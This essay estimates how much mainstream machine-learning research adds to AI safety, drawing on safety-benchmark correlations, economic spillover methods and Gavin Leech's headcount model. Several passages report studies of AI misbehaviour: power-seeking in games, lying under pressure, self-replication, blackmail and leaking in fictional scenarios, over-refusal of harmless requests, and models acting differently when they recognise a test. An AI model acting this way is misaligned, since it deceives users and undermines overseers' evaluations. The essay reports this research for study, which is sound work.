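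Safety researchers use GPQA to study how people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. But a model's GPQA score mainly reflects how much science it knows and how well it reasons. The conference version of *Safetywashing* lists GPQA as a capability benchmark.

More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, but worse on MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether a model seeks power and causes harm when it plays a game. Robustness results also depended on the test. Better models could handle trick questions that had fooled earlier models, but they were no better at resisting jailbreaks.

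The measurement of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, shows how a formula can bring capability in unnoticed. Suppose a model has the same confidence c in every answer and is right a fraction p of the time. Its Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A weak model that is right 60% of the time and claims 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A stronger model that is right 90% of the time but always claims to be certain scores 0.10, even though it is overconfident. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

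WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons, with scores reversed so that knowing less counts as safer. Its strong negative correlation with capability is therefore almost built in. Ren and colleagues think it can't be misused to claim safety progress, because nobody can improve the score by training a bigger model. But its scores follow capability as closely as ETHICS scores do, in the opposite direction, and general progress makes the problem it measures worse.

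"Safetywashing" means presenting capability improvements as safety progress. Ren and colleagues attribute it to public relations, grant applications, and the habit of accepting any work by a famous safety team as safety research. Counting safety research by who employs the researchers repeats that last mistake.

### Newer models

Desai and colleagues repeated the exercise more broadly, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were usable. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main patterns held for models from before October 2024 and for later ones.

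In 2024 Ren and colleagues called for tests that separate honesty from accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) does this by checking what a model believes and then pressuring it to say something else. Across 27 models, accuracy correlated with training compute at 0.87 and honesty at −0.60. Scores on a truthfulness quiz would mostly reflect the improvement in accuracy and not show the decline in honesty.

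Dangerous behaviour by AI agents also has little connection with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how inclined models are to take actions such as spreading copies of themselves, and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts models in fictional situations where they could blackmail people or leak secrets. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, those that did better on exams tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44, but with 40 models the correlation was only −0.16.

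Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in training. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, scores models separately for capability and for avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Two upgrades from Gemini 3 Flash raised the capability score by about 0.6 points and the score for avoiding harm by 0.11 or less.

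But even within one family, larger models can be more or less safe than smaller ones. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that larger models were safer in Google's Gemma family and less safe in the Llama and Qwen families. It also warns that the safety training behind these models is not comparable.

Safety may not be a single quality that general progress can raise. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. One underlying factor explained 47% of the variation, but the best description needed three factors, which together explained 77%. Models that refuse harmful requests also tend to refuse harmless ones, so making a model more cautious can improve one safety score and worsen another.

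### Two readings of a high correlation

A high correlation could mean that ordinary progress is solving the problem. The effort on truthfulness would then include much of the work that made models more accurate, and an extra safety researcher would add very little. It could also mean that the benchmark doesn't measure safety, in which case a better score should add nothing to the total effort on safety. We can't tell which is true from the correlation alone, because either would produce it.

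The second reading fits BBQ accuracy, which Desai and colleagues say is often the only bias score companies report for a new model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly, so better reasoning raises the score even if the bias is unchanged. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests.

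A capable model with bad aims could score highly on ETHICS, because it can recognise wrongdoing without being inclined to avoid it, and on TruthfulQA, by giving the answers it has learned are correct. Higher scores from general progress on these benchmarks are therefore very weak evidence about whether an AI system might deceive people or seek power.

The first reading fits harms that come from incompetence. A model that understands medicine better is less likely to give dangerous advice by mistake, whatever its developer's reasons for improving it. That is safety progress, and capabilities researchers made most of it. But a high correlation doesn't show how much progress they made, because Spearman's method uses only ranks. If five models, from least to most capable, score 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54 out of 100, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the best model still fails nearly half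 of the test.

The correlation between capability and safety scores may also come from safety work. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary that Ren and colleagues posted online, pointed out that more capable models are usually newer and may have had more safety training. If safety training alone determined a score, and each developer did more of it for each more capable model, capability could correlate perfectly with the score without affecting it. Crediting capabilities researchers with the improvement would then count direct safety work as a contribution from mainstream research.

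A co-author of the study agreed that the correlations do not show causation and may not persist in future models. In the study, for example, when users simply asked for something harmful, the correlation between capability and safety was −0.51 among base models, which are trained only to predict text, and 0.08 among chat models, which have had further training. That further training, which includes deliberate safety work, seems to have stopped greater capability from making models more compliant with harmful requests.

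Some high scores come from safeguards outside the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores because their companies' moderation systems blocked every attack before the models processed it. Twelve other models scored between 0.17 and 0.89. A plot of these scores against capability would partly reflect which companies had installed a filter.

Wang and colleagues found large differences in safety between developers whose models had similar exam results. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly 34% of the variation in models' rankings on blackmail and leaking, and 57% on jailbreaks. The study included only a few models from each developer, so these figures are rough, but they fit the view that a company's choices affect these kinds of safety more than general progress does.

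The choice of models and benchmarks can even change the sign of a correlation. For BBQ Ambiguous, it was −0.37 in one version of Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* and 0.29 in the conference version, which used somewhat different models and capability benchmarks. Wang and colleagues at first found an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. The apparent trade-off disappeared when they tested 18 models. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

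A low correlation doesn't prove that a safety test is good either, since random scores would also have a low correlation. Wang and colleagues found that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge, a test of whether models can recognise dangerous behaviour by agents. It would beat five of the 21 real models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can score better without being safer.

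It therefore makes sense to count outside work toward the total safety effort only where a benchmark measures a real safety property and there is evidence that general progress caused the improvement. This also affects how direct effort should be counted. Suppose a third of the 620 technical researchers on the 2025 list work on properties that better models would acquire anyway. That leaves about 413 for the remaining problems, so counting all 620 would overstate the effort on those problems by half.

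### Judging research by its effect on both

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), published two years before *Safetywashing*, proposed that safety researchers should measure how their work affects capabilities as well as safety. Dan Hendrycks co-wrote both papers. The 2022 paper calls an unintended gain in general capability a capabilities externality. It counts a method as differential progress if the method makes models safer than they would have become by default.

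For example, suppose that in ordinary models each extra point on a capability test comes with one extra point on a safety test. A new training method raises both scores by 10 points. Another method raises safety by 6 points and leaves capability unchanged. If b is the usual gain in safety per point of capability, the differential gain is

(change in safety) − b × (change in capability)

The safety gain minus the capability gain is 10 − 10 = 0 for the method that raises both scores, and 6 − 0 = 6 for the one that raises only safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "safety-capabilities ratio", but a literal ratio would be infinite for any method that improved safety even slightly and left capability unchanged.

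They used anomaly detection, the ability to notice unfamiliar inputs, to show that such progress is possible. Image models with higher ordinary accuracy were generally better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improved detection without raising accuracy much. By this standard, learning from human preferences is a doubtful safety method, because people prefer smarter models. The two researchers suggested teaching models lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of preferences about particular tasks.

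In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum essays from 2022, Hendrycks and a co-author went through research areas one by one, judging how far general progress would help each. Later measurements broadly agree with three of these judgements:

| Area | Expected effect of general progress | Later correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unnecessary power | Probably harmful | −0.46 with capabilities, on MACHIAVELLI's power score |
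| Honesty | Little evidence of help, possibly harmful | −0.60 with compute, on *The MASK Benchmark* |
| Moral decision-making | Helpful | 0.82 with capabilities for knowledge (ETHICS), −0.53 for conduct (MACHIAVELLI) |

This record is better than one would expect from *Safetywashing*, which calls intuitive arguments a poor guide to the correlations. But three areas are a small sample, and the prediction about moral decision-making was right only about moral knowledge.

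One objection to the proposal is that some dangers appear only in very capable systems, so safety researchers may have to advance capabilities to study them. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that there are plenty of other safety problems to work on, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build better systems. It is reasonable to assume that others will build them, since companies spend heavily on capabilities, but academics outside those companies may not get enough access to the resulting models to study them.

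The differential gain also leaves out adoption, which an alignment tax can reduce, so an unused method can rank above a widely used one. For example, the essays acknowledge that models that avoid power could be worth less commercially, and question whether any military would want them.

Effects on capabilities are also hard to measure in advance. A paper can show that its method leaves accuracy on ImageNet unchanged, but it can't rule out that someone will later use the method to build a better product. Hendrycks and a co-author give the example of lie detection, which might uncover knowledge inside a model that developers could then use. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a project proposal, said that nobody had tried to weigh these effects thoroughly, and that researchers might be making excuses for work they already wanted to do.

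Successful safety research can also make a safety property look like a capability. Ren and colleagues hope for training methods that make as many safety properties as possible improve with scale, and they credit learning from human feedback with doing this for toxic language. Once such a method becomes standard, larger models are safer by default, and safety scores correlate more strongly with general capability. Safety researchers can then move on to other problems, but the stronger correlation does not mean that researchers outside the field solved this one.

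Differential gain is more useful for choosing new projects than for measuring existing work. Pretraining, in which a model learns general patterns from a large dataset before it learns a particular task, made models more accurate, more robust and better at detecting anomalies. Its differential gain may be close to zero because safety and capability rose together. But a safety researcher who starts with a pretrained model has less left to do, and an estimate of the total effort on AI safety should include that help.

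## How do economists and historians measure what one field gains from another?

A spillover is a benefit that one field gets from another field's research without paying for it. Economists have tried to measure spillovers since the 1950s, starting with agriculture. Their methods could in principle replace the guesswork in estimating how much safety research mainstream machine learning is equivalent to.

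The simplest method is to study one invention closely. In *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, Griliches (1998) describes his 1958 study of hybrid corn, a product of public research that raised farmers' yields. The benefits came to about seven times the cost of the research. This was a return of about 40% a year, though many people misread it as 700% a year.

Case studies like this also have a selection problem, because economists tend to choose inventions that worked. A study of hybrid corn leaves out the plant breeding that failed. Most economists therefore turned to statistical studies that cover whole industries, including the failures.

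### The spillover pool

The standard statistical method gives each field two stocks of research. One is its own cumulative effort. The other is a spillover pool, S, which adds up the stocks of other fields after multiplying each by a weight:

S = w₁K₁ + w₂K₂ + w₃K₃ + …

Each K is another field's research stock, and each w is what Griliches calls the "effective fraction of knowledge" that the receiving field borrows from it. Suppose Nebraska's farmers can use half of Iowa's crop research, but only a tenth of the crop research from a state with a different climate. If Iowa's research stock is 200 and the other state's is 300, Nebraska's pool is 100 + 30, or 130.

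A measure of spillovers from one field to another should count only ideas. Banks gained a great deal from computer research because computers became cheap and powerful, but Griliches doesn't count this as a true spillover. The banks bought a good product for less than it was worth to them, and their own researchers learned nothing from it. Safety researchers benefit from cheaper chips in the same way, but that doesn't make chip design a form of safety research.

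The weights are the hard part. Griliches asks whether the leather industry is closer to food or to textiles, and there is no natural answer. In 1986 the economist Adam Jaffe proposed using patents. Patent offices sort inventions into technology classes, so each firm has a profile: the share of its patents in each class. Jaffe took two firms to be close if their profiles were similar. If p and q are the two profiles, the measure is

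closeness = (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …) / [√(p₁² + p₂² + …) × √(q₁² + q₂² + …)]

This is the cosine of the angle between the profiles. It is 1 if two firms spread their patents in the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. A firm's size doesn't affect the result, because the profiles are shares.

The same formula works for research fields, with topics in place of patent classes. The following shares are invented:

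| Topic | AI safety | Mainstream machine learning | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Training | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
| Evaluation | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Other topics | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.078. The square roots are 0.60 for safety and 0.80 for mainstream machine learning, so the closeness is 0.078 / (0.60 × 0.80), or about 0.16.

### Closeness is not a relevance weight

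The formula measures whether two fields study the same topics, not whether one field's work is useful to the other. Someone who trains a model to recommend films shares a topic with a safety researcher without necessarily producing anything the safety researcher can use. Using 0.16 as the relevance weight would imply that 100,000 outside researchers do as much for safety as 16,000 dedicated ones. But only 22% of mainstream machine learning in this example deals with a topic that safety researchers also study. If the other 78% contributed nothing, each person working on the shared topics would have to contribute about three quarters as much as a dedicated safety researcher, which nothing in the formula supports.

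The result also depends on how finely we divide the topics. Suppose we split "training" into training models to follow people's intentions, which includes all the safety work on training, and training them to be faster or more accurate. If the first gets 1% of mainstream research and the second 14%, closeness falls from 0.16 to 0.05, although nobody has changed what they work on.

Jaffe's measure also assumes that ideas pass freely within a class and never between classes. The design improvements that made an image network's neurons easier to read would fall under "other topics", where safety has no share, so they would add nothing to closeness. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) introduced a measure that relaxes this assumption by treating two classes as related if the same firms often patent in both. If research groups'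 publications gave training and "other topics" a relatedness of 0.3 on this measure, closeness in the example would rise to 0.36.

The same two fields can therefore have a closeness of 0.05, 0.16 or 0.36. Economists accept this variation because they use closeness only to build the pool, and then estimate from data how much the pool matters.

### Estimating the pool's effect

Let P be a field's output in a year, K its own research stock and S its spillover pool. A typical equation is

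ln P = a ln K + b ln S + other factors

Here a is the percentage by which output rises when the field's own stock rises by 1%, and b is the corresponding percentage for the pool. Economists estimate both by regression, which finds the values that best fit the records of many firms or industries. They usually subtract each firm's long-run average and each year's average first, then test whether a firm does better than usual when its technological neighbours have built up more research than usual.

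The equation also shows what a relevance weight would require. One more unit of a field's own research adds aP/K to its output. If there is only one outside field, with stock O, the pool is wO and one more unit of outside research adds bP/O. Dividing the second by the first gives

relevance weight of one more unit = (b/a) × (K/O)

With a single outside field, the closeness w cancels out and has no effect on the relevance weight. With several, it determines how to divide the pool's effect among them. The relevance weight depends on b/a, which nobody has estimated for AI safety, and on the relative size of the two stocks. From the studies available in the early 1990s, Griliches inferred that the effect of outside research, b, was between half and double that of private research, a. If that held for a field with a stock of 1,000 and an outside stock of 100,000, the relevance weight would be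 between 0.5% and 2%.

Those effects come from industry and agriculture, so they are only an illustration for safety. The equation also multiplies the two stocks, whereas the simple effort total adds them. Multiplying them builds in the assumption that outside work makes a field's own researchers more productive.

It is hard to estimate b reliably, even with good data. When a new kind of chip becomes possible, every firm in the area spends more on research and earns more, which can look like a spillover even if no ideas pass between them. Bloom and colleagues dealt with this by using changes in American federal and state tax incentives for research. A tax credit can lead a firm's neighbours to do more research for reasons unrelated to new technological opportunities. If the firm then does better, a spillover is a more likely explanation.

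Bloom and colleagues also separated two effects that earlier studies had mixed together. A firm's research can give other firms useful ideas, but it can also help that firm take their customers. A camera maker and a medical scanner maker may use the same sensors without competing for sales. Bloom and colleagues therefore used patents to measure how similar firms' technologies were, and sales to measure how much their markets overlapped. They found that the benefit from useful ideas outweighed the lost business, so research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. Small firms' research benefited society less because more of it was in technological niches.

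Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the study with 1,985 firms and 15 more years of data. They put the return on additional research at 57.7% for society and 13.6% for the firm. Using the tax method reduced the apparent effect of neighbours' research on a firm's market value by two thirds, but the effects on patents and productivity stayed about the same. Some of what looks like a spillover in a simpler study may therefore be a boom that the firms share.

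Since 2022, better language models have drawn people into both safety and capabilities research, so the two fields would have grown together even if neither had learned anything from the other. Capabilities research also both helps and hinders safety, much as a rival's research both helps and hurts a firm. It supplies tools for safety work but leaves less time to use them.

A social return adds up what everyone gains from a piece of research, so it can be very high even if one small neighbouring field gains almost nothing. Even with a perfect estimate for firms, we would still not know how much AI safety gains.

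### Research on one disease, patents on another

Medical research is a closer parallel, because public funders pay for work on particular diseases and the results are often useful elsewhere. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) followed 153,076 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2005. They linked each grant to the articles that acknowledged it, and then to the patents that cited those articles. They did not assume which disease a patent would concern or how long it would take to appear.

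To separate cause from coincidence, Azoulay and colleagues used a quirk of the NIH's rules. Scientific committees rank grant applications, and each institute funds those assigned to it in rank order until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good. Suppose two research areas each have five applications near the cutoff, for $2 million apiece. Each area could expect to win half of the $10 million it applied for, or $5 million. If one wins two grants and the other three, they receive $4 million and $6 million, and the difference is mostly luck. The researchers checked whether the luckier areas later produced more patents.

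An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies. This figure counts all company patents in the area, including those that cite no NIH research, so it accounts for any research that companies would have paid for themselves without the public money.

Half of the patents that resulted from NIH grants were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant for. Counting only diabetes treatments, for example, would miss about half of the benefits of diabetes research. This is the best evidence in this section that counting research by its stated purpose can leave out a large share of what helps a field. It doesn't show that half of the progress on AI safety comes from outside the field. Medical researchers share cells, genes and laboratory methods across diseases, and drug companies have an obvious incentive to use whatever works.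 The figure of half also depends on how the study assigned a disease to each patent, since patents linked to NIH research were linked to seven institutes on average.

Credit was as hard to divide as it is for reinforcement learning from human feedback. If research areas that contributed to the same patent shared the credit equally, the average area was linked to 12.8 company patents. If each area got full credit, the average was 102. Azoulay and colleagues explain that sharing credit makes sense when the areas could have replaced one another, and giving each full credit makes sense when all of them were essential.

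Two more of their figures seem at first to conflict:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of company patents on approved drugs cited NIH-funded research? | 42% |
| What share of NIH grants led, within 20 years, to research that such a patent cited? | Less than 5% |

Successful drugs often depend on public research, even though a typical grant never contributes to one. AI safety could easily be similar, with nearly every safety paper relying on something from mainstream machine learning while almost no mainstream paper helps safety. The relevance weight is an average over all outside work, so it depends on how much of that work helps safety. The histories of sparse autoencoders and preference training start from tools that worked, so they show only how safety research relies on mainstream work.

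The NIH study could find cross-disease benefits only because it covered a long enough period. Just 20% of the grants from 1980 to 1985 had produced research that a patent cited within ten years. The delay also varied by subject. After about 15 years, the figure was over 60% for grants on allergies and infectious diseases, and 20% for those on mental health. AI research moves faster, but an early count would still miss outside work whose use to safety nobody has noticed yet.

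### Tracing inventions backwards

Historians and government agencies had earlier worked back from finished inventions to try to settle how much basic science contributes to technology. In the 1960s, the US Department of Defense ran one such study, Project Hindsight. Teams of scientists and engineers studied about 20 weapons systems, including missiles and aircraft, and identified some 700 research "events" that had made them possible. They classed 91% of these events as technology and 9% as science. Undirected science, done without any application in mind, accounted for only 0.3%, or about two events.

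The National Science Foundation, which funds much undirected science, then commissioned a study of its own. TRACES (1968) examined five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the video recorder. It identified 341 key events and classed about 70% of them as research with no practical mission.

These findings differ mostly because the studies covered different periods. Project Hindsight concentrated on work done after 1945, less than 20 years before many of the weapons entered service. TRACES went back about 50 years and found that research without a mission was most common 20 to 30 years before an innovation, a period that Hindsight mostly left out.

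The time span would matter just as much for AI safety. A history of InstructGPT that goes back five years mainly covers work at OpenAI and DeepMind. One that goes back 15 years adds university researchers, and one that goes back 70 years adds two statisticians. All three are accurate, but they give very different impressions of who was responsible.

The two studies share other weaknesses. Both counted all events as equally important and relied on experts to decide what qualified as an event. Each also reached the conclusion that suited the agency paying for it. With so much left to judgement, this is a reason for caution, though not proof of bias.

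Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical scientists, tried to be more systematic. For a 1976 paper in *Science*, they asked doctors to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, such as open-heart surgery. With help from consultants, Comroe and Dripps then selected 529 key articles that had made those advances possible, and found that 41% reported research with no clinical aim at the time. They counted an article as having a clinical aim if it showed even a brief interest in a medical problem, so the 41% is, if anything, an underestimate.

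They also classed 62% of the articles as basic research, but Jonathan Grant and colleagues (2003) tried to repeat the study and concluded that its method was neither repeatable nor reliable. When Grant's team used citations to trace the research behind advances in the intensive care of newborn babies, they found that only 2% to 21% of it was basic, depending on how they counted. The figure for heart and lung disease could still be high, because newborn care is a different subject. But two reasonable methods can differ this much, so neither is a safe source for a relevance weight.

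Working backwards from a successful invention is useful for showing that a particular contribution happened and how. It can't be used to measure how much outside research contributed nothing, because that research never appears in the invention's history.

### Narrow and broad counts of crop research

Economists who study research productivity have to decide which research to count, as do people who estimate the effort on AI safety. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, measures research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers trying to improve it. It estimates that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

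For American crops, the technology was yield per acre. Their narrow count of research included only work on the seeds themselves, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification. The broad count added crop protection, such as research on herbicides and pesticides. Between 1969 and 2009 the results were:

| Crop | Research effort, narrow | Productivity, narrow | Research effort, broad | Productivity, broad |
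|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23 times higher | 52 times lower | 5.3 times higher | 12 times lower |
| Soybeans | 23 times higher | 19 times lower | 7.3 times higher | 5.8 times lower |
| Cotton | 11 times higher | 3.8 times lower | 1.7 times higher | 1.7 times higher |
| Wheat | 6.1 times higher | 12 times lower | 2.0 times higher | 3.8 times lower |

The yields are the same in both counts, so the whole difference comes from what the researchers chose to include. Productivity fell under both counts for three crops, though by very different amounts, but for cotton it fell under one count and rose under the other.

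The broad count grew more slowly because crop protection was already a large field in 1969. The corn figures imply that it was then more than three times the size of seed research. Adding a large, slow-growing field to a small, fast-growing one raises the total but lowers its growth rate. Narrow counts of AI safety papers have likewise grown much faster than broad ones. Dividing progress on safety by the narrow count would probably show a sharp fall in productivity.

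A broader definition doesn't always make measured effort grow more slowly, though. For computer chips, Bloom and his co-authors found that effort had risen 8-fold since 1971 on a narrow count and as much as 26-fold on a broad one. The narrow count adjusted each company's research spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. At Intel that share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010, so the narrow count left out most of the company's later research. A similar adjustment would help with companies like Google DeepMind if they published a representative share of their work.

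Their paper also considers useful ideas from fields left out of the count of researchers, such as another branch of materials science. These ideas improve the chips, so the counted researchers appear more productive than they were. Counting only dedicated safety researchers likewise overstates their productivity when they use ideas from mainstream machine learning.

Alston and Pardey, in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that this measure compares each year's productivity growth with the same year's researchers, even though research adds to a stock of knowledge that yields benefits over a long period. The objection is especially relevant to spillovers, because Griliches expected them to take longer than the effects of a firm's own research.

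The OECD describes another disagreement, over how to measure gains from agricultural research. Between 1980 and 2008, total US agricultural research effort stayed roughly constant, while corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Research stayed equally productive if we measure progress in bushels, but became less productive if we measure it in percentages, because 1.5 bushels is 1.5% of a yield of 100 and only 1% of a yield of 150.

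### Which methods would work for AI safety?

Closeness would be easy to calculate. A language model has already sorted the papers from three leading conferences into broad classes, and it could sort them by topic too. Researchers could then replace the invented shares above with real ones, at least for published work. The main benefit would be seeing which parts of machine learning overlap with safety, since closeness alone is weak evidence of usefulness.

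A regression would be much harder to run for AI safety. Economists compare hundreds of firms, whereas AI safety is a single field with one pool of outside research to draw on. Splitting it into ten subfields and following them for eight years would give 80 data points, many nearly empty because there were few safety papers in the early years. The bigger obstacle is that AI safety has no measure of output like agriculture's bushels per acre. The number of safety papers mostly measures how many people are writing them, and scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability whether or not safety research has contributed.

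The NIH method needs both funded and rejected applications, with their scores. Charities that fund AI safety have such records, but these could only show the effect of extra direct work on safety. Measuring spillovers would require a change in outside research that happened by chance, but companies pay for much of that research and don't publish what each project costs. A large company's sudden decision to stop publishing on one topic might work instead, if it affected some safety subfields and not others.

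The most practical study would probably start with a random sample of older machine learning papers, such as 1,000 from 2016, including forgotten ones, and check which of them later safety research needed. If the true share were 1%, the sample would contain about ten such papers, give or take six, which is too imprecise to tell 1% from 0.5%. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 100, give or take 20. Language models could do most of the reading, but people who know the field would still have to judge how many months of work each needed paper had saved safety researchers.

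## How large is the outside contribution to AI safety?

Nobody has yet run that study. Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* gives the best-known estimate of the outside contribution, which multiplies a headcount by a series of guesses. Leech wanted a lower bound because, if academics contributed a lot even on pessimistic assumptions, figures such as "fewer than 100 people" had made AI safety look more neglected than it was.

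### Leech's model

The model starts with the number of academic computer scientists who work on AI, which Leech put at 84,000 to 103,000. This excludes companies, every other academic discipline, and the best-known university safety groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Leech thought perhaps a third of dedicated safety work took place at universities, and counted it only as dedicated work to avoid counting it twice.

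Only some of what these academics do helps with long-term safety, which here means keeping control of extremely advanced AI systems. Leech used four percentages to estimate how much:

- C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety, the safety of existing systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety. (It is a separate percentage, not C multiplied by S.)
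- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

The formula is

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

The first term covers capabilities research that also makes existing systems safer. Leech gives the example of robustness, since a system that noise can reliably break is unsafe and also performs poorly. The second term covers research on the safety of existing systems. In both cases, only the fraction SL carries over to advanced systems.

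Leech then applied an 80% discount, counting each unit of this adjacent academic work as a fifth of a unit of direct work, because academics lose time to paperwork and their incentives favour frequent publication, short-term results and conformity. Leech set the discount very high for the sake of argument. It leaves out the advantages of universities, such as senior researchers who can train junior ones, influence on policy and access to government funding.

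The following values are only illustrative: C = 80%, S = 5%, CS = 5%, SL = 10% and a field of 90,000 people.

| Step | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety | 90,000 × 80% × 5% | 3,600 |
| Short-term safety work | 90,000 × 5% | 4,500 |
| The part of both that is relevant to long-term safety | 8,100 × 10% | 810 |
| After the 80% discount | 810 × 20% | 162 |

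On these values, 90,000 academics contribute as much as 162 dedicated researchers, which is a relevance weight of 0.18%.

Whether 162 is a lot depends on how many dedicated researchers there were in 2020, and Leech gave several overlapping counts. Leech knew of 37 people who worked on safety full time among the 94 who had posted since late 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. An annual review of the field covered about 110 researchers who had published in 2019. A mailing group for people interested in AI safety had 400 members, almost all of them junior. Total effort would be 5.4 times the direct effort if there were 37 dedicated researchers, 2.5 times if there were 110, and 1.4 times if there were 400.

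The formula can also count the same work twice. If S means all short-term safety work, it already includes the capabilities research that overlaps with it, and the first term adds that research again. Without the first term, the 810 falls to 450. The full formula avoids this double counting only if S excludes short-term safety work that also counts as capabilities research.

### The overlap between short-term and long-term safety

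SL multiplies both terms, so any error in it carries through to the result in full:

| SL | Relevant researchers | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 81 | 16 |
| 10% | 810 | 162 |
| 30% | 2,430 | 486 |
| 50% | 4,050 | 810 |

By comparison, doubling CS raises the result by only 44%. The result is also proportional to the size of the field, but the top of Leech's range for that size is only 23% above the bottom, so it is much less uncertain than SL.

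Any value of SL depends on a belief about the future that Leech calls the mid-term safety hypothesis. Its weak form is that at least some work on current systems will transfer to aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. This is plausible if developers reach AGI by scaling up today's methods. But short-term and long-term safety could be separate classes of problem, and work on one might contribute almost nothing to the other. Leech accepts that SL would then be close to zero.

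Evidence since 2020 favours a higher value, because the strongest AI systems are still large neural networks and researchers still use human feedback and probes on them. Leech's sceptics could fairly reply that a method that has worked on every model so far could still fail on one that is good at deceiving its developers.

SL also leaves out some contributions, because the formula counts capabilities research only if it first helps with short-term safety. Readable reasoning and the design changes that made an image network's neurons easier to interpret both came from attempts to improve performance, so a strict reading of the formula gives them a weight of zero.

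### Leech's check and conclusion

If the model is roughly right, academics should have produced plenty of results that matter for alignment. Leech looked for examples and listed these, along with TAMER and active reward learning:

- AIXI (2000), a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent
- Gödel machines (2003), programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that the change is an improvement
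- inverse reinforcement learning (2004–2016), which works out what someone wants from how they behave
- imitation learning, in which a system copies demonstrations
- empowerment (2005), a measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings
- adversarial training (2015), which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it
- Michael Wooldridge's research on groups of agents, which uses game theory and the theory of voting

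This list is an odd test of the model because AIXI and Gödel machines are theories of ideal agents that did nothing for the safety of systems in use, so the formula would leave them out too. They suggest that academics can contribute to long-term safety without contributing to short-term safety.

Leech was highly confident that the academic contribution was notable but had low confidence in the particular numbers. The interval around the estimate was very wide, and Leech warned readers not to trust its average. Leech later reviewed the same post and judged that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound.

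Leech still thought the result probably didn't change the priority of AI safety, because even a larger safety field would be tiny next to the investment in capabilities and highly neglected for such an important problem. Benjamin Todd, of 80,000 Hours, added that most other causes receive indirect help too.

For a review of AI safety in 2024, Leech's team later searched conference papers for good academic work that the safety community had overlooked. Leech reported that they had found some underappreciated work, "but less than I hoped". This is only a little evidence, from one search by one team, but the team wanted to find more.

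### How much does aim matter?

The strongest criticism of Leech's estimate came from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, in the comments on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Shlegeris thought there was about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right, but thought it more likely that the discount should be larger. Shlegeris argued that alignment probably needs very focused attention, so people trying to do something else will rarely help much with the core problems.

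Shlegeris guessed that dedicated researchers do about 70% of the work, weighted by value. If so, the total effort is 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times the direct effort. Someone who ignored outside work would overstate the value of an extra researcher by about 40%, which is less than the uncertainty in almost every other part of the calculation.

Shlegeris took the 70% to imply a much bigger discount than 80%. Whether it does depends on how many dedicated researchers there were. If there were 110, outside work was equivalent to about 47 more, and spreading that over the 810 relevant academics gives each a weight of 6%, a discount of 94%. If there were 400, outside work was equivalent to 171 more and the discount is 79%, almost exactly Leech's 80%. Some of the apparent disagreement about academics may therefore be about who counts as a dedicated researcher.

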